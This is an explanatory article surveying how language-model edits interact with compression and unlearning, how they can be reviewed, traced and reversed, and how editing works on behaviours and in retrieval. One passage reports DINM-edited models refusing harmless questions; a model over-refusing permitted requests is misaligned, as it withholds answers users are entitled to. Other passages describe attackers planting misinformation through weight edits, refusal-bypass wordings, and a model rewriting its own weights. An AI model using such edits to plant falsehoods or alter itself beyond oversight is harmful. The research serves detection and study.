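| MEMIT combined with | What the other method does | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | Sets a quarter of the weights to zero | 91% | 87% |
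| Wanda | Sets a quarter of the weights to zero | 95% | 71% |
| AWQ | Stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | 93% | 92% |
| GPTQ | Stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | 84% | 81% |
| RMU | Unlearns by disturbing the hidden states for dangerous topics | 97% | 96% |
| Gradient difference | Unlearns by making dangerous text less likely while training on other text to preserve it | 93% | 53% |
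| Gradient ascent | Unlearns by making dangerous text less likely, with no such protection | 48% | 0% |

The dangerous knowledge concerned biological and computer security, which has little to do with the edited facts. Still, gradient difference lowered MEMIT's score by 40 points when the two were applied in the worse order, while RMU lowered it by only one. Whether two changes could coexist therefore depended much more on the methods than on the subject matter. Gradient ascent badly damages the whole model, so its result is weak evidence about editing in particular.

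Other editing methods were sensitive to different interventions. Reversing the order of GPTQ compression and the edit changed edit success by 3 points for MEMIT, but by 36 for fine-tuning and 37 for LoRA. A programmer who patches `days_to_seconds` and then compiles the program into a smaller file doesn't have this problem, because a correct compiler preserves what the code computes. Compressing a model preserves its behaviour only approximately, so it can remove a recent correction.

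MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would not have revealed these losses. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with Wanda, reversing the order changed the MMLU score by less than one point and edit success by 24 points. A company that checked only MMLU after compressing an edited model could release it without noticing that many corrections had stopped working.

The best order also varied. Pruning (SparseGPT and Wanda) generally worked better before editing. Among the methods that store weights in fewer bits, AWQ worked better before editing and GPTQ after it. Unlearning generally worked better before compression. For a company that wants to combine unlearning, pruning and editing, this suggests doing them in that order. But the best order for editing and compression was less consistent in two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, so the company would have to test the order on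 its own model.

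## Can an edit be reviewed, tested and undone?

The repair of `days_to_seconds` would reach a reviewer as a diff, which lists the line that goes and the line that replaces it:

```
-    return days * 84600
+    return days * 86400
```

A source code patch that corrects the length of a day is short, and anyone who knows the right value can check it. The ROME edit that changes Robert Millikan's field to physics is also compact. In GPT-2 XL, 6,400 numbers for the direction of the key and 1,600 for the correction determine the change to about 10 million weights. But neither list contains the word "Millikan" or "physics", so a reviewer could verify every number and still not know what the edit does.

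A team could review the edit request, such as (Robert Millikan, field of work, physics), instead of the changed weights, and treat the editor like a compiler that translates the request into weights. Programmers rarely read compiled code because they trust compilers to preserve what the source code means. Weight editors are not reliable enough for that, since an edit can work on the prompt used to make it and fail on a true-or-false question. The reviewer therefore has to examine the weights or test the edited model.

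### Reading an edit from the weights

A reviewer who has both versions of the model can subtract one from the other to get the exact change. The reviewer may then be able to use ROME's formula to find the subject of the edit. One of the two lists is proportional to $C^{-1}k$, so multiplying it by $C$ recovers the key, apart from its length. The reviewer could then compare this key with the keys the model computes for a long list of names, and Millikan's should match best. A batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits would be much harder to read, because subtraction gives only the sum of all the changes.

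People who download a model may not have the unedited original. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation because an attacker could use weight editing to plant misinformation. According to the paper, earlier detection methods need a list of suspect facts to check, whereas its own methods use only the weights.

Some edits leave a visible trace. In GPT-2 XL, more than 80 percent of the rows in a ROME update point the same way, which raised the average cosine similarity between rows of the edited matrix from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation. In Llama 3, about half the rows of the update point one way and half the opposite way. The average similarity did not rise, so checking it would miss the edit.

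To recover the new answer, Youssef and colleagues trained part of the model to act as a decoder. They made 600 edits with known answers and put each edited matrix into the model in turn. They gave the model the same five meaningless tokens each time and adjusted one layer until the model produced the right answer for each matrix. They then tested the decoder on matrices it had not seen.

To remove an edit, they split the edited matrix into parts by singular value decomposition, as REVIVE does. A ROME edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to be among the most influential parts. In GPT-2 XL, the top part of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit itself. Deleting the top parts should therefore remove the edit. The table gives the results for single edits, using the number of deleted parts that worked best. An old answer counts as restored if the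 model's next token matches the unedited model's.

| Editor and model | New answer recovered | Old answer restored | Parts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 14 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 13 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
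| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

The decoder also did well on relations it was not trained on, with 91.2 percent accuracy for ROME in Llama 3. It failed almost completely on AlphaEdit, whose edits stand out less. Even when it works, it recovers only the answer, so a reviewer would learn that an edit makes the model produce "physics" but not whom the edit concerns. The relation is harder to recover. A simple classifier choosing among 30 relations was right for 64.9 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 26.6 percent in Llama 3. Guessing would be right about 3.6 percent of the time.

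The decoder's 600 training matrices were also edits of the original model, which the reviewer is assumed not to have. The reviewer would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect model instead, and the experiments did not test this.

The reversal method needs no training, but the reviewer has to decide how many parts to delete without knowing the right answers. Removing an edit does not always bring back the old answer. GPT-2 XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, an edit changed its answer to Venezuela, and reversing the edit changed it to Mexico. In Qwen, about a quarter of the ROME edits remained after reversal, including one that named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

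Youssef and colleagues compared Llama 3 before and after deleting 15 parts of a weight matrix and found no loss on six general tests. This suggests that reversing ROME edits does little damage to the rest of the model, but it is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, where the best result required deleting more than half of the matrix's 4,096 parts. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in groups of 100, reversal restored 81 percent of the old answers in GPT-2 XL, 59 percent in GPT-J and 49 percent in Qwen. Reversal also removes every edit it can, good or bad, whereas a programmer who reverts a patch expects to lose only that patch.

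### Taking back one edit

A team that makes its own edits can keep a copy of the original weights. Ye, Liu and Wang (2023) note in *Partial Network Cloning* that without such a copy, a network cannot be recovered after training has overwritten its parameters. The team can also save each change separately, which takes little storage because a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL is only 8,000 numbers. Subtracting the latest change then restores the previous model, apart from rounding errors.

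Subtracting an older change is less safe, because ROME measures each residual on the current weights. In the two-person example from the last section, the team first edited Millikan and then the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon. Millikan's edit had pushed Cannon's output up by 0.8, so her edit had to lower it by 1.8 to achieve the intended −1. If the team now subtracts Millikan's change, her correction overshoots:

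| | Effect on Cannon (wanted −1) | Side effect on Millikan |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon's edit made on the original model | −1 | −0.8 |
| Both edits made, then Millikan's subtracted | −1.8 | −1.44 |

The result is a model that nobody made or tested. The team can subtract edits in any order only if the later edits would have been the same without the earlier one, as when their keys do not overlap. Otherwise it has to go back to the original weights and recompute the remaining edits. Batch-equivalent editing makes this easier because it keeps running totals, so the team can remove the terms for the Millikan edit and solve again. But if several layers were edited, the totals may no longer match the keys.

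### Checks before release

KnowledgeDebugger, the tool that Benz and colleagues used for the demonstrations described earlier, provides a graphical interface for EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. The user types a prompt, adds edits to a queue, and can reorder them or switch each one on and off. For every layer, the tool lists the ten leading candidates for the next word and the rank of the new answer. In one example, an edit to layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B changes the model's answer for the capital of Madagascar to Berlin, and "Berlin" is the top candidate from layer 23 onwards. Users can export the settings and results to a file that a colleague can load, which is a reasonable start on a record for reviewers.

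The tool also reports three warning signs. A team can check two of them, the norm of the weight change and the denominator of ROME's formula, before changing the model. Benz and colleagues expect both to be around 10 for a harmless edit to GPT-2 XL. The third is perplexity on a small set of held-out texts. All three would have flagged the China edit that ruined GPT-2 XL.

Perplexity and the norm of the weight change are much less useful for detecting subtler damage. The MEMIT edits that made Anand's model worse at judging conflicting documents raised perplexity only slightly. Random noise of the same norm did almost no harm, so the norm could not have distinguished the edits from the noise. The usual specificity scores can also miss damage.

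A better release test would compare the model's answers before and after the edit. It would let the model write freely and include rewordings, dependent facts, other facts about the subject, and questions about neighbours asked after the subject is mentioned. KnowledgeDebugger does not run such a test automatically. Benz and colleagues built it to explore individual cases before larger experiments, so a few good traces would not justify a release.

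### Guarantees for chosen inputs

Tests only cover the prompts someone thought to include. For some networks, researchers can replace the test with a proof. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes an algorithm that takes a list of inputs and the outputs allowed for each. In the modified network design it uses, the algorithm either finds the smallest change to a chosen layer that satisfies the whole list or proves that no change to that layer can.

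The main obstacle is that, in a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, changing a weight alters the numbers passing through and can also alter which units are switched off. When it does, the output no longer changes in proportion to the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which units are on, while the other receives the repair and computes the output. With the on-off pattern fixed, the output depends linearly on the change to any one layer, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the smallest change that makes the repair.

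Their example is a network that returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair must bring the output for 0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and the output for 1.5 to between −0.2 and 0. Writing $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ for the changes to three weights, the new outputs are

$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The smallest total change is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$. These values give −0.8 and −0.2, just inside the limits.

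The same approach can cover infinitely many inputs, such as every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one. This requires a network made of linear pieces, where checking the corners of each piece covers everything between them. GPT-2's feed-forward layers use a smooth function, so they do not qualify. The number of pieces grows so quickly with the dimension of the region that the experiments used only lines and flat slices.

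The largest network tested was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. It recognized 18.6 percent of 752 difficult photographs before the repair and all of them afterwards. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 13 to 15 points. Two of the ten layers had no solution, and the repair attempt on another ran out of time.

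The guarantee covers only the inputs specified for the repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a classifier of handwritten digits so that it was guaranteed to give the right answer on 100 images with any amount of fog. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5 to 65.5 percent, which left about a third wrong. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5 percent and did less damage to accuracy on clear images than the repair did, but fine-tuning with other settings did far more damage.

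This kind of guarantee works badly for facts, because rewordings of a question about Millikan are separate strings of words that do not lie on a line between two prompts. Someone would have to list each rewording, and the proof would not cover a user's wording that was missing from the list.

Later work has relaxed some of the limits. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) looks for repairs that keep the network's original design, which the two-copy method does not. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) applies provable edits to BERT models that classify the sentiment of a text. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) covers Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but its guarantee concerns gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each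 part of the input. Such a guarantee does not rule out factual errors, such as calling Millikan an astronomer.

### What repairs do to everything else

A proof about chosen inputs does not rule out changes in the network's behaviour on other inputs. Fu (2024) warns in *Neural network editing* that changing weights can alter a network's behaviour globally, and proposes a repair that removes the fault with only a local change. In a comparison of 16 repair methods by You and colleagues, repairs fixed more than 5 percent of the errors without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network. All five test networks were image classifiers, not language models.

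Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual predictions change. Editable Training, a method from Sinitsin and colleagues that prepares a network for later edits, fixed 36.5 percent of one classifier's errors, or about 12.6 percent of all test images. It also caused the classifier to get another 12.4 percent or so wrong that it had previously got right. These effects nearly cancelled, so a team that compared only the accuracy scores would have seen almost no change. On three of the other four networks, the method lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent.

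Cautious methods introduced fewer errors but also fixed fewer. GenMuNN, for example, caused no new errors on four networks but also fixed none of their existing ones. Repairs also affected robustness and fairness. HUDD, which retrains a model on representative failures, was among the best at raising accuracy, but it made every classifier easier to fool with small deliberate changes to an image. 3M-DNN worsened a measure of racial fairness in a face classifier by 44 percent, while INNER improved it by a third.

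In a study by You and colleagues, combining the repaired model with the original, for example by averaging their confidence in each answer, reduced these side effects. But averaging could undo a factual correction. If the original model's confidence that Millikan was an astronomer is high enough, the average brings the error back. The team would also have to run both models.

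## Can editing change a behaviour as well as a fact?

Correcting Robert Millikan's profession looks more like changing an entry in a database than fixing a program. One stored answer replaces another, and the model still answers questions the same way. The repair of `days_to_seconds` also changed only a constant. If the function instead dropped fractions before multiplying, a day and a half would come out as 86,400 seconds. Every number in the code would be correct, so a programmer would have to change what the function does with its inputs.

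Many of the faults people most want to remove from language models are in how the models behave. A model may call functions that a software library does not contain, comply with a harmful request, or repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit.

### No subject and no single right answer

ROME and MEMIT need a subject, which supplies the key, and one particular answer to aim for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left both methods out of their experiments in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* because harmful requests do not suit these requirements. Such a request can run over several sentences without a clear subject, and a reply is harmful because of its meaning, whatever its wording. A good refusal can also take many forms.

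A key-value editor is more likely to change a behaviour when something recognizable triggers it. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues edited rules of this kind in image classifiers, using the same form of rank-one update that ROME later applied to facts. In one test, to make a classifier recognize vehicles on snowy roads, they took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. The keys were the layer's inputs at the snowy patch, and the values were its outputs at the same patch in the original photograph. After the edit, the layer responded to a snowy road much as it did to a bare one.

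The edit reduced errors on real photographs of other kinds of vehicle in snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same doctored image did not. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 percent, a difference of three images. A second edit addressed a known weakness of CLIP, which classified household objects as iPods when they had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on them. Making the model treat the written word as a blank patch corrected every such error in the test.

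Santurkar and colleagues then generated many more cases automatically, such as vehicles with wooden wheels. Editing with three examples from one class reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed. The researchers used images from the other classes to choose the layer and other settings, so someone with only the three examples might get worse results.

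These edits changed a rule that then held in situations unlike the one used for the edit. But "treat snowy road as road" already has the form of a key and a value. Someone also has to know which rule is wrong and where the new one should apply, since a classifier may need snow to recognize a ski slope.

### Common-sense judgements

Common sense does not match each subject with one correct answer. An apple can be green or red but not transparent, so an editor has no single colour to insert. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by asking GPT-2 models whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were plausible, a question with only two possible answers. GPT-2 XL initially did little better than guessing, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on the task first, which raised accuracy to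 about 77 percent on one of their two datasets. Tracing then showed clear patterns, strongest in the early layers.

MEMIT also needed changes. A judgement about soil absorbing oil depends on the verb and the object as well as the subject, so Gupta and colleagues tried editing at each of the three and searched over different groups of layers. Editing at the verb worked best on PEP3k, a dataset about physical plausibility, but worst on the other dataset, 20Q, where editing at the object worked best. These results suggest that common-sense edits have no default position, whereas fact edits can always be made at the subject.

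After the edits at the verb, the model's F1 score on PEP3k, which combines two kinds of classification error, rose from 76.5 to 91.9. The better of two fine-tuning methods reached 80.9. These scores cover statements that the editors had just repaired along with ones the model already judged correctly. A separate test looked at related statements, starting from ones that the unedited models had got wrong:

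| GPT-2 XL on PEP3k | Repaired statements correct | Paraphrases correct | Supporting reasons correct | Unrelated verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 33.6% | 31.1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 39.6% | 39.9% | 55.7% | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 99.6% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 25.9% |
| Adapted MEMIT, at the verb | 87.9% | 37.4% | 31.1% | 58.2% |

The edited model judged 37.4 percent of the paraphrases correctly, only slightly more than before and less than the 50 percent expected from guessing. It was no better at judging supporting reasons, such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil", and it changed its verdict on about four in ten statements that the edits should not have affected. The best edits on 20Q did better, with 47.9 percent of paraphrases correct and 84.3 percent of unrelated verdicts unchanged. GPT-3 wrote the related statements, so some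 of the expected answers may be wrong. Still, the edits mostly corrected individual verdicts and did little to improve the model's underlying judgement.

### Code and worked solutions

Code generation is a procedure that the model carries out one token at a time, and this gives an editor something definite to correct. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, repair each wrong token in three steps:

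1. They score the feed-forward neurons by how much each contributed to the wrong token.
2. They calculate a direction $s$ that leads from the wrong token towards the right one in the model's final hidden state.
3. They simulate a patch to each of the ten highest-scoring neurons and apply the most helpful one. If the right token still does not come first, they patch another neuron, and they undo the changes if five are not enough.

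If $r$ is the vector that a neuron adds to the layer's output, the patched vector is

$$r' = \frac{r + \alpha s}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the new vector is halfway between the old one and $s$. The method uses the smallest $\alpha$ that makes the right token as likely as possible.

Changing one neuron was usually enough to correct a wrong token. In StarCoder2-3B, a model trained on code, the share of tokens matching the reference answer rose from 81.0 to 93.5 percent for lines of Python and from 61.9 to 86.1 percent for shell commands. Knowledge neurons, the older method, raised these shares to only 82.8 and 65.3 percent. But the researchers tested each repair on the same example they used to make it, so these figures measure efficacy.

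Gu and colleagues tested whether repairing a model's output on one example also improves its output on similar ones. They wrote 450 short examples, grouped by which token should replace another, such as `yield` in place of `return`. After a repair to one example, accuracy on others in its group rose by 27 to 68 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on examples from other groups also changed by 5 to 16 points. These results show that the models repeat a substitution in similar examples, but they are weaker evidence that the models have learned when the substitution is correct.

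One repair corrected a model that called `distance.manhattan()`, which does not exist in the SciPy library, instead of `distance.cityblock()`. The repair held on a reworded question and in a task about forklift workloads, and the model still used the correct function for a different distance. This is a good result, but the model had in effect learned one function's name, and its tendency to invent functions could remain. In another case, four corrections to one command caused a new error, in which the model changed the file path `path/to/job.sh` to `path_to/job.sh`.

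Longer answers expose a further limit of editing at one token. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, found that even leading editors struggle when the new answer exceeds about 100 tokens, because a change made in the question has less and less influence on later words. AnyEdit splits the answer into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ and edits the hidden state at the last token of each one in turn. For question $X$, it searches for the change that makes the right chunk likely after the earlier ones:

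$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_{h_k+\delta}\,[Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}]$$

It then changes the weights by least squares, as MEMIT does, so that the model produces these hidden states itself. Each chunk cues the next, so if the model departs from the planned text early on, it may miss the later cues.

Jiang and colleagues report that AnyEdit improved on earlier editors by an average of 21.5 percent on long answers, including code and mathematical derivations of up to 458 tokens. They asked the edited model the original question, a paraphrase and questions about parts of the answer, then scored its output by similarity to the supplied text. A model could score well by reproducing a worked solution without being better at solving a new equation. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, object that AnyEdit's fixed-length chunks ignore the logical structure of the text,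 so they start a new chunk where the text becomes less predictable. They report better results on mathematics, code and stories.

### Harmful requests

Wang and colleagues designed an editor called DINM to make a model refuse harmful requests. It needs one request, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. DINM first finds the layer where the hidden states for the two replies differ most:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\, \|h_{\ell}^{\text{safe}} - h_{\ell}^{\text{unsafe}}\|$$

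It then adjusts that layer's second feed-forward matrix by gradient descent to make the safe reply more likely, with a penalty for changing the answer to an ordinary question. This is close to fine-tuning a single matrix, and it doesn't use a key for one subject.

The tests included harmful questions and wordings designed to get around a refusal that were not used in the edit. When both the question and the wording were new, the share of safe replies rose from 21.2 to 77.5 percent in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 48.7 to 93.6 percent in Mistral-7B. An edit based on offensive content could also make the model safer on requests involving physical harm.

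The weight change was not responsible for all of this, because DINM also adds a short instruction to every question. The table gives the average share of safe replies over five kinds of test, including the request used for the edit:

| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Added instruction only | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Weight change only | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Both | 88.6% | 96.6% |

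The instruction alone produced about half of the total improvement, and the weight change alone produced more. Choosing the layer at random lowered the averages to 80.3 and 67.9 percent. Hase and colleagues had found that a fixed default layer worked about as well as tracing each fact when editing facts, but the detoxification experiment did not include that comparison.

DINM lowered general ability in both models. Accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 55.2 to 53.4 percent in LLaMA2 and from 51.2 to 47.5 percent in Mistral. Scores for summarizing text fell from 22.3 to 20.2 in LLaMA2 and from 16.4 to 13.0 in Mistral. Part of the loss came from the edited models refusing harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they usually apologized and declined to give an opinion. In a separate comparison on Mistral, conventional training reduced accuracy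 on knowledge questions much further, to 10.3 percent with supervised fine-tuning and 6.1 percent with preference training, compared with 42.9 percent for DINM.

Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the source of harmful text, while the other methods bypass it. But their measure of toxicity in the edited weights fell by only 2.72 percent, and they describe the explanation as hypothetical.

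The edited models also tended to repeat themselves. A later study, *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026), applied DINM to six models and checked for repetition as well as harm. Strong edits nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but three of the models produced almost nothing except repeated words, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier classifies as safe. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe replies. Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable repetition.

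Dong and colleagues then edited ten unsafe behaviours one after another, with settings chosen to limit both problems. Failures fell steadily in only one model, Llama2-7B. In Qwen2-7B, results worsened after more than eight edits. Edits made in English also protected most models poorly in other languages. The test used only ten examples in one order, and a company would probably need to correct more.

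Researchers have also tried to edit moral conduct. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) introduces "behaviour editing" for agents, which are systems that let a language model take actions, and reports that it can reliably steer them in a range of ethical scenarios. This shows that editors can change many kinds of choice, but to show that one edit changes an agent's character, researchers would have to test it on dilemmas very different from the one they edited.

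### Edits that apply to every prompt

Some behaviours need no trigger because the fault can appear on any prompt. An editor can then look for a direction in the hidden state that goes with the fault and weaken whatever a layer writes along it. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \alpha\, uu^{\top}W$$

With $u = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an output of $(4, 3)$ becomes $(2, 3)$, while $(0, 3)$ stays the same. This is a rank-one change, like ROME's, but ROME gives selected inputs a new output, whereas this edit weakens one part of the output for all inputs. It avoids side effects only if $u$ represents little besides the unwanted behaviour.

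*ThinkEdit* (2025) applies a similar method to reasoning models that stop thinking too soon. It identifies attention heads that contribute to overly short reasoning and removes that contribution from their weights. Adding a behaviour that a head lacks is harder. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that a head passes on a weighted average from several positions, which dilutes the new signal. The edit works better if it also changes the weights that determine which positions the head attends to.

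A language model can choose such edits itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems, and asked it to produce fewer answers that looped or ran out of tokens. It could write code and test its edits on practice problems, but it could not use gradients. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The 9-billion-weight version reduced its own accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. The unseen problems came from the same pool as the practice problems, so they did not test the edit on a new kind of task.

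A second experiment tested whether a repair would carry over more widely, to a different kind of task. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model, which then solved almost nothing. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and repaired it using mathematics problems. The repaired copy recovered 83 percent of the original accuracy on image tasks not used in the repair. This resembles an ordinary software patch more than most weight edits do, but the researchers had created a fault with one cause in one place, whereas a behaviour learned in training may have many causes.

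*Keel* (2026) reports a narrower benefit. A frontier model edited a small model that answers questions about images. After one edit, which strengthened a single attention head by half, accuracy rose from 63.9 to 67.0 percent, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 26.4 to 22.4 percent. The editing model concluded that the change probably kept some answers from starting to loop and did not improve how the small model interpreted images.

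### How much do the results for facts apply to behaviours?

The high efficacy of ROME and MEMIT in editing facts is weak evidence that editing will work on behaviours, because many behaviours have no equivalent of a subject's key. The rule edits in image classifiers come closest to fact edits because snow on a road provides a recognizable key. Researchers had to use other methods for harmful requests and looping.

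The failures of fact editing do not rule out behaviour editing. Changing a person's employer in a model requires specific changes to other facts, which editing methods usually miss. Correcting a model that loops requires no such list of changes, and the correction would ideally apply to every prompt. DINM's results on new requests show that a behavioural edit can spread widely, but the refusal to name a court's location shows that it can also spread too far. The models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice are an extreme example of the same risk, although fine-tuning caused that change.

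In editing both facts and behaviours, narrow scoring can make a failed edit look successful, and edits can interfere with each other as they accumulate. With DINM, this interference appeared within ten edits in most of the models tested.

The evidence for behavioural repair is therefore strongest for faults that have a visible trigger or a common internal cause. It is much weaker for general habits, such as inventing software functions. Neuron Patching corrected those one invented name at a time.

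## Do corrections kept outside the weights work better?

When programmers cannot safely change a library, they often put a wrapper around it that intercepts certain calls, returns the right answer for those, and passes everything else through. A team could wrap `days_to_seconds` this way without changing the wrong number inside it. Researchers can correct a language model similarly, by storing the new fact outside the weights that produce the old one.

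### Where the correction can go

The simplest place to keep a correction outside the weights is the prompt. A note such as "Robert Millikan was a physicist" is easy to read, and removing it restores the old behaviour exactly. On the RippleEdits benchmark, such notes also corrected answers about dependent facts more reliably than ROME, a weight-editing method. But a prompt has limited room, and the model has to process every note before each answer.

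Retrieval avoids this by storing the corrections as texts. For each question, a search program finds the few texts that match it best and adds only those to the prompt.

Other systems keep a list of exceptions. SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a trained classifier to compare each question with the stored edits. If an edit seems to apply, a second, smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE stores each exception as a key vector, a radius and a value vector. When the hidden state at a chosen layer falls within the radius of a key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. A larger radius covers more rewordings of a question but is also more likely to affect other questions.

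A third group of methods adds parameters to the model. Transformer-Patcher adds a neuron for each mistake and trains it to respond to inputs like the one that caused the mistake. WISE trains a copy of part of a feed-forward layer on the edits and uses either the copy or the original for each question.

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty and colleagues (2022) write corrections as instructions of the form "if c, then q". For a model that classifies reviews, one might be "if a review gives 2 stars, then the sentiment is negative". One part of the model estimates whether the condition c holds, and another works out what q implies for the input. If the estimate is 90 percent, nine-tenths of the final prediction comes from the instruction. Someone checking the correction can read what it does and when it should apply.

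All these methods solve the problem of location, because people decide where to put the correction. None guarantees that it will hold on every path or that its consequences will follow. They differ on the other three properties of a patch:

| Where the correction is | Does the rest stay the same? | Do corrections stack? | Can people review and undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No, the note is part of every prompt | Until the prompt is full | Yes |
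| Searched texts | If the search adds nothing | Each has its own entry | Yes |
| SERAC, GRACE | If no entry matches | Each has its own entry | They can delete entries, but GRACE's are unreadable |
| Transformer-Patcher | If the new neuron stays inactive | Each has its own neuron | They can remove a neuron but not read it |
| WISE | If it chooses the original layer | Edits share the added weights | They can remove the whole copy but not read it |
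| "If c, then q" | If the estimate for c is zero | Each has its own instruction | Yes |

Most of the entries in the second column depend on a search program, a classifier or a distance threshold making the right choice.

### Editors against retrieval

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods that change or add parameters with GRACE and a retrieval system called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning). The nine included ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, MEND and WISE. The tests used six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, although not every method ran on every model. The models wrote their answers freely, without teacher forcing, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments on 96 percent of 250 sampled cases.

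These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after sequential edits covering the whole zsRE set of more than 1,000 facts. The last column covers aliases, reversed relations and other consequences of the edit.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
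| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The unedited model answered only 14.3 percent of the unrelated questions correctly, so the low specificity scores are only partly due to editing. AlphaEdit still lost about 40 percent of that baseline. Its portability was already low after a single edit, at about 10 percent, so accumulated edits do not explain the low portability.

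Moving a correction out of the weights does not by itself make it work on reworded questions. With GRACE, the model answered 60.3 percent of the original questions correctly but hardly any rewordings, much like a lookup table that needs an exact match. SCR's advantage seems to come from giving the model the fact as a sentence, which it can apply to a new question using its ordinary language skills.

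Ren and colleagues also gave the edited models SCR's retrieved texts, which makes the comparison fairer. After ten edits, AlphaEdit with retrieval scored 43.6 percent on portability, close to the 47.9 percent for retrieval alone. After the full set of edits, it scored 26.8 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for retrieval alone. The edits apparently made the model worse at using text in its context, which fits Anand's finding that edited models misjudge documents.

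Retrieval did worse in some comparisons, although the paper's abstract says that it did better "across all evaluated conditions". With single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME had an efficacy of 68.5 percent and SCR 49.3 percent. On a set of false facts about popular Wikidata subjects, SCR lowered specificity from 29.7 to 11.6 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 31.9 to 22.2 percent in Mistral, probably because it added irrelevant texts to questions. In a separate test on unrelated questions, SCR left the exact wording of 46.0 percent of answers unchanged, compared with 1.3 percent for AlphaEdit and 100 percent for GRACE.

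Three of the paper's five authors had introduced SCR the year before, so they were testing their own system against other people's. AlphaEdit was also sensitive to its settings. In one check on Llama 3.1, raising its penalty on large changes from 1 to 10 increased efficacy after sequential editing from 37.2 to 66.7 percent. In Llama 2 and Mistral, AlphaEdit failed with either value. The comparison leaves out batch-equivalent editing and StableEdit, which last much longer than most of the editors in the table. But a better sequential rule would not fix AlphaEdit's low portability after a single edit.

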